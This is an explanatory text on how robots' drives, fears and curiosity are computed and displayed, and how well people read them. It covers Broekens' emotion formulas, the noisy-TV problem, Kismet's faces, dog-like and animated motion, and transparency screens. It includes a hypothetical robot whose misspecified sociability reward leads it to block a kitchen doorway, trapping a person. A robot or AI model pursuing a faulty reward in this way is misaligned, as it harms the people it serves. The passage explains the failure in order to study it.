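Joost Broekens and his colleagues in Delft have proposed that the learning rule already contains quantities that behave like emotions. The first version is in *Joy, Distress, Hope, and Fear in Reinforcement Learning*, by Jacobs, Broekens and Jonker (2014):

joy = (reward + V(new state) − V(old state)) × (1 − P)

hope = V(current state)

P is the probability of the transition that has just occurred, so an expected event produces less joy than a surprising one. Distress is negative joy, and fear is negative hope. When the home robot first meets someone in the doorway, the first bracketed term in the formula is 20. By the fourth evening it is 2.5, because the robot now expects the visit. If the visit has become almost certain, the second factor reduces the joy further.

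Jacobs and colleagues tested the formulas on a simulated agent that collected rewards in a maze. Joy and distress appeared before hope and fear, as they do in infants. Joy faded when the same reward kept coming, fear faded over time, and randomness in the task made joy and distress more intense. The researchers could not confirm that lower expectations reduce hope and make joy or distress stronger.

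The formula for fear fails when good and bad outcomes cancel out. If the robot on the landing has a 50 per cent chance of meeting someone, worth 20, and a 10 per cent chance of falling, worth −100, the landing's value is 10 − 10 = 0. The robot would then have neither hope nor fear, although it has good reason for both. *Fear and Hope Emerge from Anticipation in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2016) avoids this by keeping the good and bad outcomes separate. Its agent learns a model of what tends to follow what and uses it to simulate possible futures. The agent multiplies each future's probability by the prediction error that future would bring. The highest result is its hope and the lowest is its fear, so on the landing it has a hope of 10 and a fear of −10.

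They tested this on an agent walking near a cliff. When it simulated 100 futures of up to four steps, it detected the cliff at every distance tested, from one to four steps away. When it looked only two steps ahead, or simulated only 15 futures, it sometimes missed the cliff from three or four steps away. An agent of this kind can also report which event it fears, because the calculation identifies a particular future, whereas a robot whose fear was just a low value could not.

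Broekens later extended the idea to all emotions, with fear as the anticipation of a negative prediction error. Oddly, this means the robot's fear disappears once it has learned everything about a bad situation, because it expects the loss in full and has no error left to anticipate. It still avoids the stairs. Under the 2014 formula, the fear would remain as long as the value was negative. Broekens defends the newer version by pointing out that people also react less to dangers they have got used to. Someone on a narrow mountain path is frightened at first and calmer after a few hours, because slipping comes to seem less likely.

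The theory leaves out much of animal fear. Broekens excludes startle, which he regards as a hard-wired response that needs no assessment of whether things have become better or worse. He also excludes mood, so the theory doesn't cover lasting anxiety. Animal fear doesn't always follow expectations either. Sanchez and colleagues cite research showing that fear conditioning occurs even when the individual knows that the stimulus is harmless. Broekens says explicitly that a machine running his model only simulates emotion, just as a weather simulation produces no rain. The evidence for his labels so far is that the signals rise and fall roughly as emotions do. He leaves it to future research to match the signals to measured intensities of emotion.

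### Three formulas for curiosity

Curiosity is an intrinsic motivation, so a robot can compute a reward for it without knowing what its sensors measure. Roboticists have tried several formulas, and these three lead to quite different behaviour:

- Prediction error: the difference between the next sensor reading and the robot's prediction of it.
- Learning progress: the robot's average prediction error some time ago minus its average error now.
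- Predictive information: H(Sₜ) − H(Sₜ | Sₜ₋₁), where Sₜ is the next sensor state and Sₜ₋₁ the last one.

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A sensor with four equally likely readings has an entropy of 2 bits. The second term is the uncertainty that remains about the next reading once the robot knows the latest one. Predictive information is therefore high when the readings vary a lot but each can be predicted well from the one before.

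*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) recounts that early work rewarded surprising observations and that later work refined this by rewarding learning progress. An invented example shows the reason for the change. The home robot faces a blank wall, a television showing static, and a mobile that moves through four positions in a fixed order. The static also has four patterns, all equally likely. While the robot can only guess, its error averages 10.

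| What the robot watches | Prediction error | Learning progress | Predictive information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 bits |
| Television static | stays at 10 | 10 − 10 = 0 | 2 − 2 = 0 bits |
| Mobile | 10 at first, 0 once learned | 10 − 4 = 6 during learning, 0 afterwards | 2 − 0 = 2 bits |

A robot rewarded for prediction error will end up in front of the static. The mobile stops producing reward once the robot can predict it, but the robot can never learn to predict static, so that reward never runs out. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. The home robot would have this problem if its novelty drive depended on how far its readings differ from its predictions, because static would then keep the drive satisfied all day.

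Rewarding learning progress instead keeps the robot from being drawn to the static, since an error that stays at 10 shows no improvement. Oudeyer and Kaplan built their Paris robots on this principle. The method works only if the robot compares errors for the same sort of situation. Otherwise it could turn from the static to the wall, see its error fall from 10 to 0, and count that as progress. A run of lucky guesses about the static can also look like learning for a while. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still describes robust exploration around such noise as an open problem, and proposes a new method for monitoring learning progress. It also cites evidence that people monitor their own learning progress when they explore.

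Predictive information resists noise for a different reason. Static makes the next reading more uncertain, but knowing the last reading doesn't reduce that uncertainty, so the two terms cancel. The mobile still scores 2 bits after the robot has learned its sequence, whereas a robot driven by learning progress would have lost interest by then.

The protection is less complete in practice than in the formula. Scheunemann and colleagues ran a version of it on their small rolling robot, using an approximation that goes back only two steps. The approximation assumes that prediction errors are small and that the noise does not depend on how the robot controls its movements, so the rule that adjusts the robot's behaviour leaves out the noise term. The researchers concede that these assumptions no longer strictly hold once a robot interacts with people, but they argue that its behaviour still stays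 varied.

*Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) bases curiosity on expected free energy, a quantity from a theory of how brains minimise surprise. It compares robots with no curiosity, with curiosity about sight, touch and their own movements, and with curiosity about all their senses, including spoken feedback. Ten robots with different random starting points went through 60,000 rounds of learning. With full curiosity, they reached an average success rate of 85.1 per cent on goals they had not learned, after learning only a third of the possible combinations. Robots without curiosity could eventually generalise about as well, but they took much longer.

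A robot driven only by curiosity may have little reason to do anything in a house it knows well. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) contrasts curiosity with rewards based on internal variables that the agent needs to keep running. These rewards continue to shape behaviour when nothing outside is new. The home robot could have both if learning progress refilled its novelty level. It would then turn away from television static to look for something it could learn, but a low battery would still send it to the dock.

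### What the robot learns and what stays fixed

In all these designs, experience changes one part of the robot and leaves another part alone.

| | What stays as the designer set it | What experience changes |
|---|---|---|
| Wants | the drives, their ranges, and the rule that turns a drop in total drive into reward | the values of places, cues and actions |
| Fears | which events count as losses, and how large each loss is | the values of states that lead to a loss, and any model of what follows what |
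| Curiosity | the formula, and the sensors it applies to | the robot's predictions, and therefore which situations still bring reward |

The learning rate, the discount factor and the update rule normally stay fixed too. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that in animals, evolution set the preferred levels and the exponents. Scheunemann and colleagues' robot has two neural networks, one that produces its movements and another that predicts what its sensors will register. A fixed rule updates both networks while the robot runs. Even when the formula doesn't depend on what the sensors measure, the designer steers the robot by choosing which sensors to include. A spherical robot whose inputs include its turning speed will try spinning in both directions at different speeds. Adding a sensor for forward and backward acceleration leads it to explore how spinning relates to travelling.

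Since learned values come from the reward function, a mistake in that function can produce wants that nobody intended. A designer who wants the home robot to be sociable might give it a point for every minute that a person spends within two metres. If the robot happens to stop in the kitchen doorway while someone is cooking, that person can't leave and the robot keeps earning points. The doorway gains value, and the robot learns to block it, even though the learning process is working correctly.

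The noisy-TV problem is a mistake of the same sort. The engineers wanted the robot to explore, but they rewarded prediction error, so it watches static. A robot can also misjudge how far an event will satisfy a need. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to their mouths, but not one that sent the same amount straight to the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals compute reward from the taste and feel of food or water, which normally predict its effect on the body. Saccharin makes this estimate wrong because it tastes nourishing but provides no energy. Kismet relied on a similar estimate from its face detector, which accepted a stuffed cow as company. A robot that learned from that estimate might come to prefer the cow to its owner, because the cow is always present.

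Keramati and Gutkin also simulated overeating. They added a fixed bonus for very tasty food to the usual reward, which is the drop in drive. The agent began 50 units below its preferred level and kept eating until it settled above that level. Something similar would happen if an engineer tried to make the home robot friendlier by giving it 10 extra points for every five minutes spent with someone. Once its company level has passed 80, the top of the range, staying another five minutes raises the total drive by 5, and leaving lowers it by 4. The robot would normally leave, but with the bonus it earns 5 points for staying (10 minus 5) and only 4 for leaving, so it stays, at least until its battery runs low.

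More experience won't correct any of these wants, and will only make the robot quicker at getting into the kitchen doorway. The robot learns by comparing the reward it receives with the reward it expected, and both come from the faulty reward function.

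## How a robot shows its drives, and how well strangers recognise the display

If the owner of a home robot knows that it keeps stopping in the kitchen doorway because it wants company, she can coax it to a better spot, even though she can't rewrite its reward function. Designers have tried to show people a robot's drives through its face, movements borrowed from cartoons and dogs, and screens that list the drives. They have also tested these displays on people who had never met the robot. Most of the tests asked people to name an emotion, but a person can name a robot's emotion correctly without knowing which drive caused it.

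### From an event to a face

Kismet's facial expression is the last step of a calculation that Breazeal describes in her 2003 paper. The calculation starts with small processes called releasers. Each one detects a single condition, such as a toy moving too fast and too close, a goal the robot has just achieved, or a drive that has left its range. When a releaser becomes active, the software tags it with three numbers that the designer has chosen, each between −1250 and 1250. Arousal measures how stirring the condition is, valence how pleasant it is, and stance whether the robot should approach or withdraw. A threatening toy has an arousal of 1200, a valence of −1000 and a stance of −1000.

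Drives enter the calculation in the same way but affect only arousal and valence. A drive within its range adds positive valence and moderate arousal. Too little stimulation adds negative valence and low arousal, and too much adds negative valence and high arousal.

The tags then pass through a set of filters, one for each emotion. The filter for fear accepts high arousal, negative valence and a withdrawing stance, and it averages the values it has accepted. The closer this average lies to the middle of the region that Breazeal assigned to fear, the higher the filter's output. If the filter has accepted nothing for one of the three dimensions, its output is zero. The emotion's activation is then:

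activation = filter output + bias + persistence − decay

The bias works as it does for Kismet's behaviours. Persistence stops the robot from switching rapidly between two emotions, much as a bonus kept the home robot on its dock. Decay returns the emotion to its resting level within seconds. The robot selects the emotion with the highest activation and sends its arousal, valence and stance to the motors.

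The motors blend a small number of ready-made facial postures, each of which is a setting for the ears, brows, eyelids, lips and jaw. Six of them belong to the extremes of the three dimensions, and a simplified version of the formula uses only those:

face = [a × surprised + (1 − a) × tired] + [v × content + (1 − v) × unhappy] + [s × accepting + (1 − s) × stern]

Here a, v and s are arousal, valence and stance, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the rescaling is linear, the threatening toy gives a = 0.98, v = 0.1 and s = 0.1. The surprised posture, with its raised ears and wide eyes, therefore gets a weight of 98 per cent, and the unhappy and stern postures get 90 per cent each. Kismet also has three special postures for intense anger, fear and disgust. As the robot's state approaches the point for fear, a grimace gradually replaces the mix of accepting and stern postures.

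The same numbers also control the neck. High arousal straightens it and low arousal makes it slump. An open stance makes the robot lean forward, and a closed one makes it shrink back. Valence has no effect on posture, so a person who could see only the neck couldn't tell directly whether the robot was pleased.

Breazeal added stance to a scheme by the psychologist James Russell, who had mapped facial expressions by arousal and pleasantness alone. His scheme puts anger and fear close together because both are unpleasant and high in arousal. Stance separates them, since an angry animal typically attacks and a frightened one runs away. This makes the robot less likely to show one emotion when it should show the other.

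### Fear in a tired robot

In an earlier version of the software, Breazeal averaged all the tags, which failed when the robot was tired and a threatening toy appeared. If tiredness has an arousal of −1200 (an invented value), it cancels the toy's 1200. In her account, the result was neutral arousal and slightly negative valence, which was too mild to produce fear, so the robot did nothing to protect itself. The filters solve this problem because the one for fear ignores low arousal, so tiredness no longer cancels the toy's 1200 and a tired robot can still be frightened.

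Breazeal also considered wiring particular releasers directly to particular emotions. That would have worked for the toy, but she could not see how it would work for drives, because a drive's contribution changes over time. The same drive may support interest at one moment, sorrow later, and fear when someone overwhelms the robot.

Each emotion has two thresholds, a lower one that changes the robot's face and a higher one that changes its behaviour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that fear rises by 100 units a second, the face changes at 400 and the robot turns away at 900. The person shaking the toy has five seconds when the robot looks frightened but hasn't turned away. It may not need to turn away if she stops, and if she carries on, its expression has at least given her a clue to why it turned.

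If the gap between the thresholds is too wide, the robot will often look frightened and then do nothing, and people may learn to ignore the expression. If the gap is too narrow, the face changes too late to warn them. The warning also depends on people recognising the frightened face, which was the hardest of Kismet's expressions to recognise in a photograph.

### Seventeen people with pictures, seven with video

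Breazeal gave a questionnaire about Kismet's facial expressions to 17 people, 12 of them children aged 12. None of the five adults had seen the robot before, though some of the children had read about it in a magazine. Each page had a large colour picture of Kismet with one of seven expressions, and people chose the best match from ten words, so guessing would have been right 10 per cent of the time. In a second test, seven people, six of them aged 12, watched video clips in which the robot used its face and neck together. They chose from seven words, so guessing would have been right about 14 per cent of the time.

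| Expression | Correct from a picture (%) | Correct from a video (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 76.5 | 86 |
| Disgust | 70.6 | 86 |
| Fear | 47.1 | 86 |
| Joy | 82.4 | 57 |
| Sorrow | 83.4 | 86 |
| Surprise | 82.4 | 71 |
| Stern | 53.8 | not included |
| Interest | not included | 71 |

In the pictures, people mistook fear for joy as often as for surprise. Breazeal attributes the confusion with joy to the lip motors, which made the corners of the frightened mouth curl up slightly. People recognised joy less often in the videos than in the pictures, mostly because they mistook it for interest. The mistake is understandable because the robot also perks its ears and looks attentive when it smiles.

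The average was 70.9 per cent for pictures and 77.6 per cent for videos, and Breazeal suggests that seeing the robot move makes its expressions easier to recognise. That may well be true, but these numbers are weak evidence for it because the video test had fewer wrong words to choose from and left out the stern face, which had been one of the hardest. For the six expressions in both tests, the averages are 73.7 per cent for pictures and 78.7 per cent for videos.

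The samples are also very small. In a group of seven, one child choosing a different word moves a score by 14 percentage points. Eight of 17 people recognised fear in the picture, and six of seven recognised it in the video. The 95 per cent confidence intervals are 23 to 72 per cent for the picture and 42 to almost 100 per cent for the video, which overlap so much that the apparent benefit of movement could easily be luck. The tests do support the claim that people did better than guessing, because even the bottom of each range is above chance. They can't establish which expressions are easiest, or how well adults in general would do. Breazeal notes that children's ability to recognise expressions is still developing at 12, so adults might do better.

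Giving people a list of words to choose from also makes the task easier than it would be in a living room, where visitors have no list. Someone who sees only that the robot looks unhappy can use the list to rule out joy, interest and surprise.

In both tests the robot posed each expression on request, so they tested only whether people could read its face. In a later study, five women aged 23 to 54 spoke to the working robot, Kismet, in various languages, trying to praise it, scold it, soothe it or get its attention by tone of voice. According to Breazeal, all of them used its face and posture to judge whether the message had got through. One kept scolding after the robot lowered its head and stopped only when it frowned. Several said they felt terrible or guilty when it looked sad. However, each woman knew what she had just said to the robot, and one already knew the robot well. A drooping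 head is much easier to interpret just after a scolding than without that context.

### Why a sad face doesn't identify the drive

A visitor who wants to help may correctly recognise that Kismet looks sad and still not know whether to talk to it or fetch a toy. Too little company and too little play both contribute negative valence and low arousal, so either can make the robot look bored and eventually sad. If the two causes were equally common, a visitor who recognised sorrow every time would still pick the right drive only half the time.

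The problem comes from the design of the display. Kismet has three drives, and each can be within its range, understimulated or overwhelmed. That makes nine conditions, but they produce only three kinds of tag: contented, bored and distressed. The face therefore can't show which drive is responsible. Events are tagged on the same three dimensions, and a scolding gives negative valence and low arousal, just as boredom does, so a robot that has just been scolded can look like one that has been left alone all day.

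Timing adds to the confusion. Emotions come and go within seconds, while drives change slowly and affect what Breazeal calls the robot's mood. Kismet shows one emotion at a time, which she considers an advantage because it keeps the face clear. But a lonely robot that has just achieved a small goal may smile, and someone who looks at that moment will see no sign of loneliness.

The visitor can learn more than the sad face shows by holding up a toy and watching the robot's reaction. Interest suggests that the robot is seeking toys, while disgust suggests that it is seeking people. Parents do much the same with a crying baby, offering milk first and then checking the nappy. This works if the person has the time and the right objects, and if the robot's reaction is easy to recognise.

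A designer could instead build the missing distinction into the display. The home robot might make the same sad face when it lacks company or charge, but look towards the front door for company and towards its dock for charge. A test of this display would have to ask people to choose the active drive from a list of drives, which neither of Kismet's recognition tests did.

### Movements borrowed from animation

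Many robots have no real face and must show what they are about to do by moving. This is difficult when a robot stands still to plan a movement and then suddenly makes it. In *Expressing Thought*, Takayama, Dooley and Ju (2011) report that even robotics researchers sometimes mistake a planning robot for an idle one and narrowly avoid its arm when it suddenly moves. Animators solved a similar problem long ago. A cartoon character about to snatch cheese from a mousetrap looks at it first, long enough for the audience to see the character deciding.

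Doug Dooley, a character animator at Pixar, used this idea to animate a model of the PR2, a real robot. The robot opened a door, delivered a drink, ushered someone into a room, or asked a person to help it plug into an outlet. In half the versions, it showed forethought by looking where it was about to turn, shifting slightly towards the person or object, and moving its torso a little. In half the versions, it reacted to the result, rolling off briskly after a success and slumping away after a failure.

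In the study, 273 participants watched the clips online, wrote down what they thought the robot was trying to do, and rated how sure they were. Forethought raised their confidence from 5.20 to 5.69 on a seven-point scale but did not significantly affect whether they were right (p = 0.37).

Accuracy varied far more with the scene. People identified the robot's aim 84 per cent of the time for the door, 78 per cent for the outlet, 64 per cent for the drink and only 29 per cent for ushering. As Takayama and colleagues point out, a door in the picture strongly suggests that something will happen with it. The scoring may also explain part of the difference. An answer counted as correct if it contained one of two keywords, which for ushering were "direct" and "greet". Someone who accurately wrote that the robot was showing a guest where to go would have scored nothing.

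The outlet scene comes closest to a test of a drive, since a robot that wants to plug in presumably needs charge. The 78 per cent result is encouraging, but the staging left few other explanations for the robot's behaviour. At home, a robot near a wall socket might also be near furniture, a window and a pet, which could make its aim harder to recognise.

Showing forethought also made the robot more appealing and more approachable. Reacting to the result raised ratings of how smart it seemed from 3.86 to 4.72, almost as much as succeeding at the task rather than failing did. These may be good reasons to animate a robot well, but the viewers who saw forethought were surer of their interpretations without being measurably more accurate. That could be worse than no display at all, because an owner who feels certain that her robot wants company has less reason to check its battery.

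### Movements borrowed from dogs

Human faces are hard to build, and most useful robots don't need one, so a group of ethologists and engineers in Budapest based a robot's displays on dogs, which express emotion with the whole body and which people seem to understand without special training. Their study, *Humans attribute emotions to a robot that shows simple behavioural patterns borrowed from dog behaviour* (Gácsi et al., 2016), used a PeopleBot, a wheeled robot with a screen on top, one working arm and no face. An operator drove it through five short scenes. For joy, it approached, lifted its arm and spun partly round while making high chirps. For fear, it came forward slowly, backed off, turned and left in silence. For sadness, it backed away, turned aside, lowered its arm and stayed still, with a long, low sound. The other two scenes showed anger and a neutral state, and a Belgian malinois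 acted out all five.

The 81 participants were students who did not know what the study was about. The first time they watched the clips, they described what was happening. Depending on the clip, between 12 and 57 per cent of them mentioned an emotion in the robot or a behaviour that implied one, compared with 31 to 68 per cent for the dog. The second time, they chose from the five states and were right 75 per cent of the time for the robot and 78 per cent for the dog, where chance was 20 per cent.

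The 75 per cent figure measures how well people can match the display to a label once they know that emotion is the subject, while the lower figures measure how many think of emotion without a prompt. For some clips, very few did. Those who did were about as accurate as they later were with the list, so the main obstacle was noticing that the robot was expressing anything. Seeing the dog clips first made people better at labelling the robot clips, but owning a dog made no difference.

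A quarter of people labelled the robot's fear neutral, and 26 per cent labelled its sadness fear. The robot backs away and turns aside in both the fear and sadness scenes, so it makes sense that people confused them. According to Ghafurian (2022), a 2018 study by Korcsok and colleagues tested six displays on an abstract agent based on biological rules, and people also confused fear and sadness more often than any other pair. This mistake could lead people to respond wrongly to a robot that needs help, since a frightened robot may need more room and a lonely one less.

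Confidence predicted accuracy no better here than in the animation study. On average, people were slightly more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, but the participants who were most confident overall were not reliably the most accurate.

A person was steering the PeopleBot, so no drive produced its behaviour. *Emotion Attribution to a Non-Humanoid Robot in Different Social Situations* (Lakatos, Gácsi and colleagues, 2014) describes an earlier experiment that came closer to showing what a robot wants. People played with MogiRobi, a robot with an antenna for a tail and two movable parts for ears. It too had a hidden operator, though the players didn't know it. The robot wagged its antenna at one ball and fetched it. When the other ball came out, the robot lowered its antenna and ears, backed off and kept as far away as it could. Each person played for a minute with each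 ball, then for a third minute with whichever ball they liked. The analysis covers 48 people, after the researchers excluded 23 because of technical faults or mistakes in procedure.

Nearly everyone, 95.8 per cent, said the robot had reacted differently to the two balls, but they disagreed about why. In answer to an open question about what the robot felt towards the ball it avoided, 33.3 per cent mentioned fear and 35.4 per cent said it was indifferent or neutral. Some thought it hadn't recognised the ball. For the ball it liked, 47.9 per cent mentioned happiness and 33.3 per cent interest.

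In the last minute, the typical player spent 97 per cent of the time with the preferred ball. Players may have understood what the robot wanted and given it that, or they may have chosen that ball because a robot that brings the ball back is more fun to play with than one that runs away. Their behaviour during the avoided ball's minute suggests less understanding. They called the robot, pointed, held up the ball and told it to fetch more often than they did with the preferred ball. This is a sensible response to a robot that isn't paying attention, but with a frightened robot it amounts to pushing the feared object closer.

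In a second experiment, Lakatos and colleagues found that people could tell from the robot's greeting whether it had broken a rule while they were away. People can evidently learn from a display about something they never saw, provided they know the possibilities.

In *Does a "robot dog" need legs, ears, and tail?*, Lakatos, Holthaus and colleagues (2025) put this kind of behaviour into two very different animal-like robots, Miro-E and Unitree Go1. They studied which intentions and emotions primary school children saw in each, to find out how much particular body parts matter. Harris (2011), in *Exploring the Affect of Emotive Motion in Social Human Robot Interaction*, built robots to study the style of movement, such as whether it is slow, smooth or sporadic, and concluded that style strongly affects the emotions people see in a robot.

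### A screen that lists the drives

The most direct way to show a drive is to write its name on a screen and light up the name when the drive takes control. Engineers first wanted such screens for themselves. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson observe in *Robot transparency* that designers, like users, have difficulty working out what their robots are doing just by watching them. In *Improving Robot Transparency* (2017), they tested whether a screen would help people with no preparation.

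Their robot was a small tracked vehicle that wandered around a pen looking for humans. It had six of what they call Drives: Sleep, Protect Motors, Moving So Look, Detect Human, Emergency Avoid and Roam. Not all of these are drives in the homeostatic sense. Sleep is one, because its priority climbs steadily until the robot has slept, and Protect Motors is close, because it takes over when the motors draw too much current. But Emergency Avoid is a reaction to a nearby obstacle, and Moving So Look is a rule that the robot must scan ahead while it moves. The screen showed all six in a diagram and highlighted the active parts, without further explanation.

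In the first experiment, 45 people watched a five-minute video online. About half saw only the robot, and the others also saw the diagram. In the second, 55 adults watched the real robot at a science centre in Bristol, with the screen either on or off. Everyone then answered open questions about what the robot was doing and why. One researcher, who did not know each person's group, scored the answers for accuracy.

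| | Robot only | Robot and screen |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, online (0 to 6) | 1.86 | 3.39 |
| Accuracy, in person (0 to 6) | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood its objective, in person | 50% | 89% |
| Said it was thinking, online | 36% | 65% |

The screen nearly doubled accuracy in both settings, and the differences are very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0065 and p = 0.0013). This is better evidence than the Kismet tests provide, because the samples were larger, the people were mostly adults, the answers were open-ended, and a second experiment with different people found the same effect. Unlike the forethought in the animation study, the screen made people more accurate as well as more confident.

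They were still often wrong. An average of 3.52 out of 6 is about 59 per cent, yet 89 per cent of that group said they understood what the robot was trying to do. Some people with science or engineering degrees thought it was mapping the room, looking for certain colours or preparing to throw something into a bucket. Wortham and colleagues think that people without an accurate idea of the robot made up a plausible story from whatever was in the pen. People were especially bad at recognising the Sleep drive. The screen highlighted it whenever the robot stood still with its lights off, but only one person in the online group with the screen gave sleep as the reason for the robot's stops. The wording of the question was part of the problem, because the robot also paused to look around. When the researchers reworded the question for the second experiment, six people answered it correctly.

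Even this study didn't quite measure whether people can read a drive. Participants answered questions about the robot's task, its stops, its flashing lights and the person interacting with it, but they didn't have to say which drive was active at a given moment. Asking that with the screen on would only have tested whether they could read a label. A more useful test would be to switch the screen off after a while and see whether people could then identify the drives from the robot's behaviour alone.

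A screen is also of little use when the robot is in another room or its owner is busy cooking. In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers instead had the robot say aloud which behaviours it was choosing, and found that this improved people's understanding about as much as the visual display did. Wortham's 2018 doctoral thesis, *Using Other Minds*, covers these experiments and several more, and average accuracy did not exceed 59 per cent with any version of the robot. On video, the talking robot also made people much more confident that they understood it, and Wortham wonders whether talking robots might deceive us more easily than silent ones.

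He also dressed the robot in a simple bee-like cover. People found the bee more intelligent and more likeable than the bare robot, even though the two behaved almost identically. They also understood it somewhat better, possibly because they looked at it more closely. But the display of its drives improved their understanding less than it had for the bare robot, seemingly because they paid attention to the bee at the expense of the display.

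## How people infer a drive from what a robot does

At home, an owner often has no screen to consult, and many robots have no face. When she sees the robot roll across the room and stop at the window, she has to work out what it wants from its movement and whatever else she knows. People readily make this kind of inference, even about things that have no wants.

### Wants in moving shapes

Heider and Simmel (1944), in *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, showed students a film of about two and a half minutes, made by moving cardboard cut-outs between exposures. In it, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a side that opens like a door. They asked 34 women to write down what happened, without suggesting that the shapes were alive. All but one described the movements as the actions of living beings, usually people but in two cases birds. The exception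 used almost entirely geometric terms but still slipped into calling the large triangle "he".

Another 36 women were told to treat the shapes as people, and their answers were very similar. Thirty-five described the large triangle with words like "aggressive" or "bully", and 33 said the disc went into the house for protection or to escape the fight outside.

The students' agreement doesn't show that their interpretations were accurate, since the cardboard shapes had no drives. Heider and Simmel wanted to know which features of the film led to which interpretation, not whether the interpretations were correct. They concluded that people can't infer a motive from a movement alone and rely on the surrounding events. When the disc enters the house during the fight, viewers see it as hiding. When the large triangle goes through the same door just before it chases the disc around inside, they see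 it as pursuing the disc.

A third group of 44 watched the film backwards. All but two still saw the shapes as people, but their stories had little in common. One was about a prisoner and his executioner, and another about parents arguing over a child. In one scene the large triangle now moved in front of the other two. Four women wrote that the others were chasing it and five that it was leading them, depending on the characters they had already given the shapes.

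The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined vehicles with very simple wiring. Suppose a small cart has two light sensors at the front, and each one drives the wheel on its own side. A lamp to the left makes the left wheel turn faster, so the cart swerves right, away from the light. If the builder crosses the wires, the cart turns towards the lamp and speeds up as it gets closer. Most people would probably call the first cart timid and the second aggressive, but someone who knows the wiring can predict how both carts will move without using either word.

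The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues for using such words anyway. We can treat a thing as if it had beliefs and desires, work out the sensible thing for it to do, and predict that it will do it. He calls this the intentional stance. It rests on the principle of rationality, which Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) describe in *Action understanding as inverse planning* as the expectation that agents will tend to choose the actions that achieve their desires most efficiently, given what they believe.

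The stance is useful where its predictions come true. "It wants to hit the lamp" correctly predicts that the second cart will turn if someone moves the lamp. But an animal that wanted the lamp would try to go round a sheet of glass in its way, while the cart would just push against the glass. The stance works better for the home robot. "It wants to charge and thinks the dock is still in the hall" predicts that the robot will look in the hall first, even if its owner has moved the dock to the study.

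### Reasoning backwards from an action

A planner starts with a desire and some beliefs and works out an action. An observer has to go the other way. Baker and colleagues treat this as a problem in probability and solve it with Bayes' rule. They infer goals, but the rule is the same for drives:

P(drive | action) ∝ P(action | drive) × P(drive)

The left side is the probability that a drive is at work, given what the robot has just done. It is proportional to the probability that the drive would produce that action, multiplied by the drive's probability before the action. The observer calculates this product for each possible drive, then divides each product by the sum of them all to get probabilities.

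Suppose the home robot rolls to the window while a neighbour is in the garden and a lorry is unloading in the street. A visitor who knows that the robot has drives for charge, company and novelty might reason as follows. The numbers in the second and third columns are invented.

| Drive | Probability beforehand | Chance that this drive would send it to the window | Product | Probability afterwards |
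|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 5% |
| Company | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.120 | 42% |
| Novelty | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.150 | 53% |

The visitor can nearly rule out charge, because the dock is elsewhere, but she has learned little about whether the robot wants company or novelty. Then the neighbour goes indoors while the lorry keeps unloading. If the robot wanted company, it would now have little reason to stay. Suppose the chance that it stays is 0.8 if it wants novelty and 0.1 if it wants either charge or company.

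| Drive | Before the neighbour leaves | If the robot stays | If the robot goes away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 5% | 1% | 9% |
| Company | 42% | 9% | 71% |
| Novelty | 53% | 90% | 20% |

This one observation is more informative than watching the robot approach the window at length, because the two leading explanations lead to different predictions about what happens next. The calculation assumes that the same drive stays in control throughout and that the robot has noticed that the neighbour has left.

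The result also depends on the starting probabilities, so two people can reason correctly from the same movement and reach different conclusions. If the owner knows the robot has been alone all day, she might start with 0.8 for company and 0.1 for each of the others. When it rolls to the window, she would put company at 0.81, while the visitor leans towards novelty.

A more serious problem is that an untrained observer may not consider the right drive at all. Someone who has never thought that a robot might look for novelty will divide the probability between company and charge, giving company 89 per cent. If the robot stays after the neighbour leaves, her estimate will not change, because this is equally unlikely under both explanations. This may be how some of the science-centre visitors who watched Wortham's robot became confident that it was mapping the room.

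Baker and colleagues tested whether people's judgements follow the rule. Sixteen people watched a dot, described as an intelligent alien, move through a simple maze with three marked goals, and rated how likely each goal was. They rated two goals about equally likely while the dot's path was about equally efficient for both, but the ratings shifted sharply once it stepped towards one. In this experiment, the version of the model that best matched people's ratings allowed the alien to change its goal along the way. An observer of a robot with several drives would do well to allow for such changes too, and to give recent actions more weight than old ones.

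Inferring a goal was easier in the experiment than it is in a living room. Participants knew from the instructions that each alien was heading for one of a few goals in the maze, whereas a visitor watching a robot has to work out the possible goals herself.

### Drives that watching cannot tell apart

Baker and colleagues describe the problem of working backwards from actions to beliefs and desires as ill-posed, meaning that the evidence doesn't determine a single answer. Different combinations of belief and desire can lead to the same action. Suppose the home robot goes into the empty kitchen at five o'clock. It may need charge and believe that the dock is still there, or it may need company and expect someone to come in and cook. If each action is equally likely under both explanations, an observer who starts out favoring one by 60 to 40 will still favor it by 60 to 40 after a hundred observations.

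When two drives would produce the same behaviour, a change in circumstances can sometimes show which one a robot has. In a quiet house where only people do anything unexpected, a drive for company and a drive for novelty will send a robot to the same places until something else happens, such as a lorry arriving. Similarly, an observer could not have told whether Kismet was satisfied by people or just by moving faces until someone brought out the stuffed cow.

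A robot's wish for company can also look like spite. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) extends inverse planning to social goals, such as helping or hindering someone who is trying to open a box. By this kind of reasoning, a person who can't leave the kitchen because the robot is in the doorway could fairly conclude that it wants to obstruct her, since blocking the only exit is an efficient way to do so. She could test this by sitting down in the living room. A robot that earns points for being near people should join her there, even though it has nobody to obstruct.

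Other ties hold in every possible situation. The home robot acts on whichever drive has the highest activation, provided it is above 10. If an engineer doubles every weight and bonus in the sums and raises the threshold to 20, the robot will make exactly the same choices as before, so nobody could detect the change by watching it. This doesn't matter to an owner who only wants to predict what the robot will do. But it means that behaviour reveals the strength of a drive, such as loneliness, only in comparison with something else, such as the robot's other drives or the effort it will make.

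Learning also makes a drive harder to infer. A robot that waits by the front door may need company, or it may have learned to value that spot even when it doesn't need company. An experimenter could check by changing the level of its company drive, but the owner can only give it plenty of company first and see whether it still waits there.

### What gives an observer more to go on

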